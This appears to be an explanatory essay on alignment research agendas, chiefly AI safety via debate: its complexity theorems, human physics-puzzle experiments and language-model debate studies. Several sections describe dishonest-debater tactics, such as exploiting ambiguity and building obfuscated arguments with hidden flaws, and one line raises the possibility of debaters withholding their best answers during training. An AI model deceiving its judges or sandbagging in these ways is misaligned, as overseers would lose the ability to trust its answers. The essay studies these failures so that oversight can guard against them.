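# Alignment research agendas with a small theory group and many experimenters: debate, heuristic arguments and developmental interpretability

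## Research that must be done in order and research that can be shared out

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Researchers also look for ways to prevent these systems from causing unintended harm and to keep them under human supervision and control, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the British government's AI Security Institute. Much of the difficulty concerns future systems, because methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones.

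Many alignment researchers train, test and monitor existing models. Far fewer try to work out mathematically when a training method, or a way of inspecting a network, can be trusted. A few research agendas combine both kinds of work, with a handful of people developing a theory step by step and a larger group running experiments to test or support it. Funding can quickly add experimenters. Whether it also advances the theory depends on how much of the theorists' work can be divided among more people.

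### A toy case

Nate Soares, who in 2022 led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit known for theoretical work, gave a hypothetical example. In it, aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people in all areas, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people can work on independently. The other 100 consist of four chunks, each of which takes 25 years however many people work on it.

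The 900 person-years are parallel research, which many people can divide up and do at the same time. The 100 are serial research, whose steps have to be done in order, so adding people shortens it only a little.

With N people, the whole job takes about 1,000/N years, but never less than the time needed for the serial part. That minimum depends on whether the four chunks can run in parallel.

| Researchers | Years, if the four chunks run side by side | Years, if each chunk must wait for the one before |
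|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 | 100 |
| 40 | 25 | 100 |
| 80 | 25 | 100 |

When the serial chunks and the five-year pieces proceed side by side, going from 20 people to 40 halves the total time to 25 years. Four people work on the serial chunks throughout, while the other 36 finish the 180 pieces. Going from 40 to 80 finishes the pieces ten years earlier, but the whole job still takes 25 years because the serial chunks do.

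Soares did not say explicitly that the chunks can run side by side, but his example only works if they can. He wrote that if AGI is 26 years off, work that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if that work delivers all 900 parallel years. If the chunks had to be done one after another, 26 years would never have been enough. At least one reader nevertheless understood the steps as consecutive, and restated the argument with three steps of at least five years each, for a minimum of fifteen. The warning about lost time holds on either reading, but four theorists can work at once if the chunks run side by side, and only one can if they must be done in order.

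The numbers are invented, and Soares said his real picture was more complex. As historical support, he argued that general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each took one researcher who withdrew for years to rework the basic concepts. He added that fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, and that a new generation, trained in those concepts but not attached to them, then finds better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, a five-year crash programme will be too short. He considered observing how current models behave the most divisible kind of alignment work and searching for the right concepts the least divisible, with much of the field in between.

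### Do researchers add up?

Soares made a related claim that strong alignment researchers "don't stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in roughly a quarter of the time. He saw that each newcomer with enough vision to lead a line of work started a new one, which did not speed up the existing researchers' work.

One explanation is that compatible collaborators are rare. A researcher with experience in academia guessed that, even among competent people interested in the same topic, the odds of finding two who think about a new problem in the same way and also get on well are between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* attributes part of the problem to how alignment research is written. It argues that much of the work resembles philosophy more than science, with long chains of reasoning built on intuitions, and that later researchers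 cannot build on it. If loose foundations are the problem, a mathematical agenda with fixed definitions should absorb newcomers better than the rest of the field does, but theorems will not help if the problem is a shortage of compatible collaborators.

Part of the problem is common to all research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that doubling every input to a factory at least doubles its output, but two research teams that write the same paper contribute no more than one team would. More researchers help only as far as somebody can split the research into different useful tasks and combine the results. The essay calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology" and treats it as an input that can be scarce even when researchers are plentiful.

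The fullest case for more parallel work is a memo by Ryan Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*. Kidd helps to run MATS, a programme that places aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors. He gave five reasons:

- AI may arrive too soon for the existing teams to finish.
- Agendas should fail for different reasons, so that one mistake does not sink them all.
- The field has no settled paradigm and needs more plans, above all for the worst case.
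- New funders will back less suitable leaders if the field has trained too few good ones.
- Organisations should stay small, because one that outgrows its capacity to manage research loses its focus.

His point about time is the strongest because it starts from Soares's own premise. Soares expected only a handful of years between the first rudimentary AGI and the end of the time available. If the work that must be done in order takes 25 years, a team that works on it steadily will probably run out of time anyway, while extra people can at least try other agendas, in case one turns out to be shorter. MATS said in 2023 that it aimed to make the field as parallel "as is prudent", and acknowledged that careful serial research would suit a world with more time. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a grant for outside research, makes a similar case for work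 that would not necessarily fail when the company's own work does, because the methods OpenAI relies on might not scale as it expects.

Kidd argued that the scarce people are research leads, who can picture what might go wrong and choose projects accordingly. Short, intensive courses can train many research engineers because they need only machine learning tutors, but leads need mentors, who are few. He cited Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit that shrank partly because it could not train or hire more research managers, and MIRI, which took on five people at once when a suitable lead arrived during a long hiring freeze. These are two anecdotes in a memo written as notes, but both suggest that growth depends on having enough leads. Kidd calls contributors a "serial bottleneck", because a shortage of them slows each team down, and leads a "parallel bottleneck", because a shortage of them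 limits how many teams there can be.

One commenter replied to Soares that his examples all came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, while engineering speeds up a great deal when a country assigns many more people to it in wartime. A defender of Soares answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem because nobody knows, even in principle, what solving it would involve. Once somebody does, the defender said, an enormous number of engineers can work on it. Another commenter doubted that success requires a full theory, and suggested that a working craft might be enough to align AI systems at about human level. Those systems could then help to align their successors, provided that the craft always stays ahead of the systems' abilities.

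The most important objection for the division of labour was that putting serial work first requires knowing which serial work is worth doing, and that knowledge may come from parallel research. A theorist who works for ten years on the wrong definition uses up serial time, just as someone who hastens AGI does. Experiments could therefore help a theory that they cannot speed up, by showing early that it has gone wrong.

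Kidd and Soares disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Kidd wanted more small teams, each with its own lead, and he doesn't imply in his memo that ten extra people would help one theorist finish a proof sooner.

### What experiments can do for a theory

A mixed agenda has a theoretical core, which consists of the definitions, conjectures and proofs that its claim to produce safe AI depends on, and the few people who develop them. Its empirical periphery consists of the experiments, measurements and tools, and the larger group who produce them. Feedback to the core occurs when an experimental result leads the theorists to change or drop a definition, assumption, conjecture or protocol. Drift is experimental work that continues under the agenda's name although its results no longer bear on the theory. It can happen without bad faith, since experiments can easily continue after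 the question that prompted them has stopped mattering to the theory.

An experiment can serve a theory in five ways. Older sciences provide examples of most of them, and several come from an argument among commenters on *PSA*, a June 2026 forum post about how few people work directly on aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

1. It can test a prediction. Einstein derived gravitational waves from general relativity in 1916, and the LIGO observatory detected them in 2015.
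2. It can measure an assumption. The physicists who built the first experimental nuclear piles understood that a chain reaction would grow once each generation of neutrons produced a larger one. They could not calculate from first principles whether a given pile would get there, partly because trace impurities affected the answer, so they had to measure.
3. It can break a protocol. A protocol here is a set of rules for an exchange, such as who may speak when and what a judge may see. An experiment breaks it when a participant finds a way to win that the theorists had meant to rule out.
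4. It can supply a phenomenon to explain. Special relativity began, on one commenter's account, as an answer to inconsistencies that experiments had uncovered.
5. It can turn a theoretical quantity into a usable tool. The engineers of the first stealth aircraft used a theory of how surfaces and edges scatter radar waves to compute an aircraft's radar signature from its shape. One commenter credited shape with cutting the signature by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, against about 10 for absorbent materials; another asked for better evidence, since the estimate seemed to rest on a single expert.

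The services differ in how much they can change a theory. A failed prediction or a broken protocol forces the theorists to respond, but a good tool may not, because the number it produces can be useful for reasons that have little to do with the theory that suggested it. Tools are also the easiest service to staff. Once one person has shown how to compute a quantity, fifty others can each compute it on a different network, and most of their results may never reach the theorists.

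The commenters disagreed about whether theory or experiment comes first. One argued that nearly every science since the eighteenth century grew out of trial and error backed by a narrow understanding, and that theory usually came later. Another replied that no realistic budget would have produced an atomic bomb or a stealth aircraft by trial and error alone. Both positions allow for researchers using a partial theory to decide what to measure, then using the measurements to correct the theory. The work on nuclear piles fits this pattern better than general relativity does.

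### Three agendas with a core and a periphery

Debate is a training method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, and its theory concerns when the honest side wins. Heuristic arguments, the approach of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), are formal arguments that estimate a quantity, such as how often a neural network will behave badly, from the structure of the network's computation. They do not prove their estimates, and further arguments can overturn them. Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a network during training, and Timaeus launched in 2023 to pursue it. The field draws on singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematics of models in which many parameter settings give the same function.

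Each of these theories is about something experimenters can already study, whether an argument with a judge, a set of weights or a training run. Agent foundations, the branch of alignment research that asks what goals, reasoning and optimisation are in general, mostly lacks such an object, so it has a core of theorists but few experimenters around them. One commenter on *PSA* thought theoretical alignment was in a slump because nobody could see how it connects to large language models, the technology behind current chatbots. A reply pointed out that ARC's work does connect, since ARC plans to apply its methods to those models.

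Purely empirical programmes, by contrast, need no theoretical core. Their work includes monitoring a model's written reasoning, attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and training small models to misbehave so that researchers can study them. This work divides well among hundreds of people and can be very useful. Its claim to safety doesn't depend on a set of conjectures. If an attack succeeds, the developers patch the model or change the training. Irving, Alex HT and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent*, doubted that such programmes at AI companies would give grounds for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence. In a passage quoted in *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026), they called the companies' approach "essentially reactive" and asked for principled reasons to expect that alignment seen in controlled settings will carry over to settings nobody can control.

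They had a stake in this verdict because they wrote it to launch a new organisation, now called Resolution, which brings together leading researchers in debate and developmental interpretability. Not everyone who values theory agrees with them. A commenter on *PSA* who ranked ARC's work among the most promising thought it would be a huge mistake to conclude that incremental progress on current models does not help.

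The new organisation also expects to use theory to decide which automated experiments are worth running. Its founders' phrase, as published by Resolution, is "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". That may be true when the proof's assumptions hold for the systems in question, but experiments are needed to find out whether real debaters and real networks satisfy them.

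## Debate: how experiments with people changed the theory

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, and training rewards each system for winning.

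In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither debater brings up beaches or February temperatures, because switching to a new argument concedes the old one and loses the debate. The complete case for Bali would be a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters always choose their best move, the end of that path shows which answer the whole tree supports.

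The method therefore works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues called this their central claim and said that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

### What a judge can decide with help

To study the game mathematically, they replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can solve the problems in the complexity class P. If an AI system proposes a solution and the judge only checks it, the two can solve the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find.

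A debate adds an opponent, Bob. If each side makes one statement, Alice wins if there is a statement she can make that the judge will accept for every reply Bob could give. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. The proof is only a few lines because complexity theorists already knew that conditions of this form can express every problem in PSPACE.

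Counting primes shows how the judge can settle a debate with so little work. Alice states how many primes there are below some large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. She splits that half again, and so on until a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range of a million numbers takes about 20 rounds.

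Bob can only do this if he knows which half contains the false count. The theorem assumes he does, because it gives the debaters unlimited computing power and has them play perfectly. It also treats the judge as a fixed algorithm, without a person's moods and blind spots. The authors described the complexity results as analogies and did not expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE.

This first version of the theory came from a proof. In the paper's one experiment, the judge was a classifier that identified handwritten digits from only the few pixels the debaters revealed. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The result was encouraging, but because the judge was a program and the statements were pixels, it could not show whether a person can catch a skilled liar.

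### Physics puzzles and dishonest experts

OpenAI tried that next, with people in all the roles. *Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran in the second half of 2019. People who understood a physics question well stood in for powerful AI systems. One argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a clearly worse answer by whatever means worked. A judge without their expertise had to pick the right answer.

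Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that depend more on understanding concepts than on calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to work out whether the water level will fall, stay the same or rise when the ice melts.

The team began with free-form debates in statements of up to 350 characters. They planned to show the transcripts to many paid online workers and compare the workers' accuracy with their guesses before reading anything and their guesses after reading one explanation of either answer. The workers rushed, but the more serious problem was that debates still did not work reliably when the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate.

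The team replaced the statistical comparison with a much higher standard. Judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. To reach this, the team repeatedly ran debates, looked for a dishonest tactic that won, and changed the rules to block it. They mostly debated among themselves, because the rules still had failures that were easy to find.

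Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, published in December 2020, listed the problems and the fixes. The main ones were these:

| Problem | Rule change |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater dodges questions and steers away from weak points | Debaters break arguments into short claims, and each round goes deeper into one disputed claim |
| Every claim is true, but together they mislead | A debater can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
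| A phrase has several meanings, and the debater picks one later to suit the attack | Cross-examination |
| A debater keeps returning to the same question, so the debate never ends | Choosing which claim to pursue costs a debater part of the score |
| A debater who claims 99.99% certainty beats an honest estimate of 98% in 98% of cases | Scores reward accurate probabilities instead of wins |

Ambiguity changed the theory most. In a debate about a melting iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. On one reading the displacement increases but the water need not spill, and on the other the displacement doesn't increase at all. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could switch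 to the reading that made that step true. This trick was hard to explain to a layperson in 250 characters.

Cross-examination prevents this retreat. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy does not know which step has since been attacked. If the copies agree on the meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that fails on that reading. If they disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Unlike software, people can't be copied, so the team let human players go back and change earlier moves when an answer surprised them.

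The experiments changed the core theory when a tactic that beat honest human debaters led to a new rule, cross-examination, and the rule led to a stronger theorem. With cross-examination, debate can solve problems in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, which is thought to be larger than PSPACE. The researchers thought the rule also helped in practice, but they published no win rates for debates with and without it. The new theorem still assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power.

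### Obfuscated arguments

That assumption failed next, when Barnes played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She knew that, without friction, both jets had to travel equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that one jet would go farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't identify the error.

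By the end of 2020 the researchers had concluded that a dishonest debater can often deliberately construct an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a flaw that neither the honest debater nor the judge can locate. Even when both debaters know that the conclusion is false, the honest one can only say that there is a flaw somewhere.

An obfuscated argument is easy to build. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and argues "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody knows which. The debater then supports each claim in the same way, which gives four claims, again with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

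Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one hidden flaw, and the judge has time to check one step. A random choice finds the flaw with probability 1 in 1,000. Checking 100 different steps raises this to 1 in 10, and a 90% chance takes 900 checks, which is close to reading the whole argument. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can lead the judge to it in about ten rounds by picking, each time, the half of the remaining steps that contains it. A debater who doesn't know has to guess which half to pick, and the chance of ten correct guesses in a row is again about 1 in 1,000.

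The judge can't distrust all long arguments either, because honest ones are often just as long. The checked step is always correct in a sound argument, and correct 999 times out of 1,000 in the obfuscated one. An undecided judge who sees one correct step should become about 50.03% confident that the argument is sound.

The problem is much milder when an argument can tolerate some errors. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, a dishonest argument for it must contain at least 100 flaws, and checking 22 random steps finds at least one of them about 90% of the time.

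Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the honest debater's computing power is limited, debate can only establish what the debaters could have written out in full for someone to check. In complexity terms, they lowered their claim about what debate can decide from NEXP to MA, the class of problems with proofs short enough for a randomised algorithm to verify in polynomial time.

Their evidence was informal: as far as they could tell, they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, but when a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, they replied that they had not tested this systematically. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that optimal play might be computationally intractable. The debates showed that this difficulty also arises in ordinary language, on puzzles from a popular physics book, and that a person can produce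 it almost at will. After that, theorists could hardly treat the assumption of unlimited computing power as a harmless simplification.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Almost three years later, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest debater and the judge have limited time, while the dishonest debater can still have unlimited computing power. This step came from a proof, which started from the gap in the 2018 theorem and borrowed ideas from research on checking computations done by an untrusted computer. The paper mentioned obfuscated arguments among the open problems.

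The theory describes a task as a list of instructions that takes T steps to carry out. Some steps depend on human judgement, which the theory represents as an oracle, a black box that returns a person's answer to a question. During training the debaters predict these answers and only the judge consults real people, so the human time required depends only on how often the judge needs to do so.

The simplest version with cross-examination has three moves:

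1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step.
2. Bob either accepts the result or names one step that he considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

An honest debater needs roughly T log T computing steps to play this game. The judge's time grows only with the logarithm of T, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. In the 1,000-step example, Bob goes through all 1,000 steps and points to the flawed one. Alice can't hide the flaw, because the protocol requires her to write out steps that Bob can check one at a time.

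People do not always agree, so the authors also proved a version in which the oracle's answers are random. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. She and a copy of Bob each contribute a random number, and these two numbers and her probability determine the result of that step. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks one of her probabilities is wrong. Suppose a language model is reviewing studies on caffeine and learning, and Alice excludes one, saying that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters about that study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

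In this version, the theorem also limits how sensitive the final result may be, because small errors at many steps can add up to a large one. If every probability in the oracle shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K times δ. The honest side then wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises this further. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves human effort only when K is small. For some tasks K is as large as T, which removes the saving.

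The fixed number of samples the judge needs can still be large. With K equal to 1, the formula in the published protocol gives around 20 million samples of human opinion on the disputed step. The authors advised readers to trust the constants in their computer-checked version of the proof over those in the paper. The theorem describes how the required work grows, but a practical protocol would need much smaller constants.

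A more basic limit is the length of the written argument. If Alice writes a large piece of software, she must also explain how every part of it works, in enough detail to answer any reasonable criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, pointed out that a computation that is short for an AI system can become impossibly long when written out for people. To avoid this, debaters would have to go back to exploring only one path through the argument, where a dishonest debater can obfuscate again.

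### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem with a proof in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, four and a half years after an experiment had raised it. They cited the natural emergence of obfuscation in the human debates as a reason to take it seriously.

In earlier recursive debates, Bob had to find the flaw in the argument. In the new protocol, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob only has to estimate how likely each claim is, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

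1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim under discussion into q subclaims that she says settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw from these probabilities shows what they imply for the claim. On average Alice gains if Bob's new numbers differ from his earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if they differ in the other direction. The amount depends on the size of the difference.
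5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round starts from there.
6. After d rounds, human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates in the comparison.

To see why this helps Bob, suppose Alice splits the 1,000-step argument into ten parts, each part into ten pieces, and each piece into ten steps. Bob knows that there is one flaw but not where it is. He says that exactly one of the ten parts is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one, so each has a 90% chance of being right. If Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, she can't tell which estimates are too low. If she bets that a part's chance is higher than 90%, she wins a little nine times out of ten and loses nine times as much the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Under the old rules she would have won 999 debates out of 1,000.

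The main theorem has two halves. Soundness covers a dishonest Alice. Whatever strategy she uses, there is a Bob who needs only somewhat more computing power and who keeps her average reward below

(probability that her answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more and ρ measures how delicate the argument is. Completeness covers an honest Alice. If she can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is stable enough, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob at all. Training that rewards Alice for her score should therefore push her towards correct answers. In the equilibrium that the authors analysed, where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best reply, she answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε. The theorem's conditions have to fail rarely enough for the chosen ε.

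Completeness requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being changed, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ times ε. This must hold however the errors in different subclaims are related. The authors' example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. Overturning the majority requires discrediting a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study changes with probability 1/4 and the conclusion changes for certain, so ρ is 4.

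A chain of ten steps that must all be correct is less stable. A single error placed at random affects any given step with probability 1/10 but always ruins the conclusion, so ρ is 10. In training, the number of debates needed before the reward carries a useful signal grows like ρ^d. With three rounds (d = 3) and ρ equal to 10, training needs on the order of 1,000 debates, which is no better than checking steps at random. If ρ were 4 at every split, it would need on the order of 64.

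Without stability, Bob can still defeat false arguments, so the protocol remains safe in that respect, but it is less useful because he can also defeat delicate true arguments. Mathematical proofs are one example, and the authors suggested that debaters could hand mathematical subclaims to Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

The soundness proof starts with a Bob who assigns equal probability to every combination. Whenever a test built from Alice's strategy can distinguish his estimates from the truth, the procedure uses that test to correct them. The proof bounds the number of corrections, so the final Bob isn't much larger than Alice as long as q is small. Nobody can run the procedure, because each correction requires knowing the truth. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but ordinary training has to find him.

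The definition of stability has changed since the 2025 preprint, which had an error in its main theorem. The preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given others. The July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, repaired the proof and joined the paper as authors. This change to the core of the theory came entirely from checking a proof, and probably no experiment would have revealed the error.

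### What remains unproved

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, described all the existing debate protocols as insufficient in at least some way. It refers to the 2025 definition of stability, but most of the gaps remain after the correction:

- An honest Alice has to estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to pursue. Nobody has shown how far theorists can relax this.
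- The construction of Bob takes exponential time. The institute thinks this is probably unavoidable, but has no proof.
- Most real tasks include at least one unstable step. If Alice misreads the question, for instance, ten good pieces of evidence won't help.
- Several pieces of evidence make an argument stable only if they don't all depend on the same source, and a judge may not be able to tell.
- People make systematic errors, and a debater could steer the debate towards questions that people reliably get wrong.
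- Debaters might withhold their best answers during training so that the training never reinforces them.

The protocol also dropped the exchange of arguments and counterarguments, and the institute asked whether theorists could restore it without making obfuscation possible again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues added that they don't know whether stability is necessary. Their guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure that the judge reaches the right verdict in any particular debate.

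I would separate the gaps that need a proof from those that need a measurement.

The question of whether Bob's construction must take exponential time is theoretical, but experimenters can measure how stable real arguments are and how often people's errors coincide, including with language models as debaters.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of a debate and its question the judge has to read. For a computation by a circuit of 1,024 logic gates, 13 bits are enough. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a faulty one. The judge reads the ten bits that identify the gate, then its output and its two inputs. More generally, they proved that a judge can decide everything that efficient debate can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

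This was again a proof without an experiment. As in 2018, it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which gate is faulty. The result shows how little a judge has to read once a debater has found the flaw, but it does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

### People and years

| Step | People named | Date | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate game and PSPACE theorem | 3 authors | May 2018 | Proof |
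| Structured rules and cross-examination | 4 main researchers, plus contractors | July to December 2019 | Experiment, then proof |
| Obfuscated arguments | 2 main researchers, 6 helpers, plus contractors | December 2020 | Experiment |
| Doubly-efficient debate | 3 authors | November 2023 | Proof |
| Prover-estimator debate | 3 authors | June 2025 | Proof, for a problem found by experiment |
| Bits a judge must read | 6 authors | February 2026 | Proof |
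| Corrected stability condition | 3 new co-authors | July 2026 | Proof |

Only the 2019 experiments have a stated duration, two quarters. None of the papers reports person-years, and the gaps between publications, such as the 35 months before doubly-efficient debate, include time the authors spent on other work.

The theory group stayed very small throughout. Irving worked on the 2018 paper, the 2019 experiments and all three later theory papers, while moving from OpenAI to Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute and finally Resolution. Brown-Cohen and Piliouras co-wrote all three later papers. The experimental group was not much larger, and it made its discoveries after it stopped collecting judgements from online workers. Chen, Li and Xun show that newcomers can still contribute to the theory. The theorem was precise enough for them to discover that it was wrong, and they repaired it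 about a year after the preprint appeared.

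## Debate between language models: which assumptions the experiments test

The debates of 2019 and 2020 depended on a few people who understood both physics and the rules. Language models can produce thousands of debates, and most later experiments on debate used them as debaters, judges or both. Such experiments could test assumptions that the theorems rest on. One is that training reaches an equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. Others are that an honest debater can find the flaw in a dishonest argument, and that the judge then checks it.

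### Short arguments and hurried readers

The early tests used people in every role, partly to collect arguments for training models. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a collection based on stories of around 5,000 words. Fourteen hired writers argued for the right answer or for a tempting wrong one, in at most 500 characters and with up to three quotations. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds per question and saw the story alone, with the quotations, or with both the quotations and the arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the quotations but no arguments.

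The two arguments in each pair ignored each other, so the team then added counter-arguments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 16 judges chosen for doing well in a pilot had up to five minutes for each judgement. When the judges had little reason to abstain, they answered 74.8% of questions correctly without arguments and 72.2% after reading arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

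These results bear on Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Two people who graded a sample of the arguments rated those for correct answers more highly, but the difference in quality did not help the judges. The experiments provide little evidence about the theorems because no debater could press an opponent on a weak point.

### Hiding the story

To test a method for supervising superhuman AI, researchers need questions that they can answer but the judge cannot. The usual solution is sandwiching, in which a non-expert judge uses the method and the researchers compare the judge's answers with an expert's. Finding suitable experts is expensive, so many experiments create a knowledge gap artificially by letting only the debaters read a story.

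Julian Michael describes the first of these experiments in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), he and his colleagues hired about half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The debaters could show the judge quotations that the software certified as genuine. The experiment compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, where a model tries to please an evaluator and has no opponent. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. But according to a later summary by Google DeepMind researchers, debate was not effective when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

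One question from Parrish and colleagues shows how debate can help a judge who cannot see the text. The question is what an alien ship is mainly concerned with. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and in the wrong answer the masters are bounty hunters. The honest side points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The judge cannot confirm this, but a single quotation would disprove it, and the opponent has a strong incentive to find one. If no quotation appears, the judge has good evidence that the claim is true.

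This explains why honest quotation can help, but the design leaves out obfuscated arguments. Both debaters have the whole story, which is short enough to search, so the honest one can usually find the passage that settles a dispute. An obfuscated argument requires a flaw that the honest debater cannot locate, and hiding the text only from the judge does not create one. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, a list of research problems, treats simulating human limitations and studying obfuscated arguments as separate tasks. It recommends partly hidden information for the first, citing the 2023 experiment as an example, and elsewhere calls for a set of questions on which obfuscated arguments would succeed.

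### Do better debaters help the judge?

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and others, 2024) kept the hidden story and used language models as debaters. The researchers made some debaters more persuasive, for example by generating many statements and choosing the one a model judge rated most convincing. As the debaters got better at winning, the judges became more accurate. Human judges were also more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

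This is the best-known evidence that persuasion favours truth, and it tests an assumption the theorems depend on. If dishonest debaters gained more from skill than honest ones, debaters would lead judges away from the right answer as they approached optimal play.

In consultancy the trend went the other way, but Michael identified a problem with comparing it to debate. The model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, and consultants argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. A judge this trusting gets half of its answers right whatever the method's merits, so part of debate's advantage came from the judge trusting consultants too much.

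Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, corrected this by training a judge whose confidence matched its accuracy. They also trained the debaters through preference learning, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse statements. They measured skill by how often each version of the model beat the others. Judges still became more accurate as the debaters improved, and debate was the only method with a significant gain. The story remained hidden from the judge, and the experimenters assigned the sides, so the training could show that debaters learned to argue but not that they learned to choose true answers.

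The debates also lacked the structure on which the theorems depend. In 2023 Anthropic described its version as one continuous conversation without a tree of claims, in which the judge considered the entire argument instead of focusing on a single disputed point. Anthropic expected this to be less brittle, but thought it would make some questions take an enormous amount of work to resolve and might make others impossible to resolve. In the theorems, the judge has less to check because the debate follows a single dispute. A judge who reads the whole transcript loses that advantage, and results from such debates cannot show whether the recursive protocols work.

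### Judges who lack skill

Another question is whether debate helps a judge who can see everything but understands less than the debaters. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit when readers had some access to the story, and in the experiments by Khan and others, debate's advantage shrank once the judge could read the story. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggested that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence, and that judges had not become better at checking arguments.

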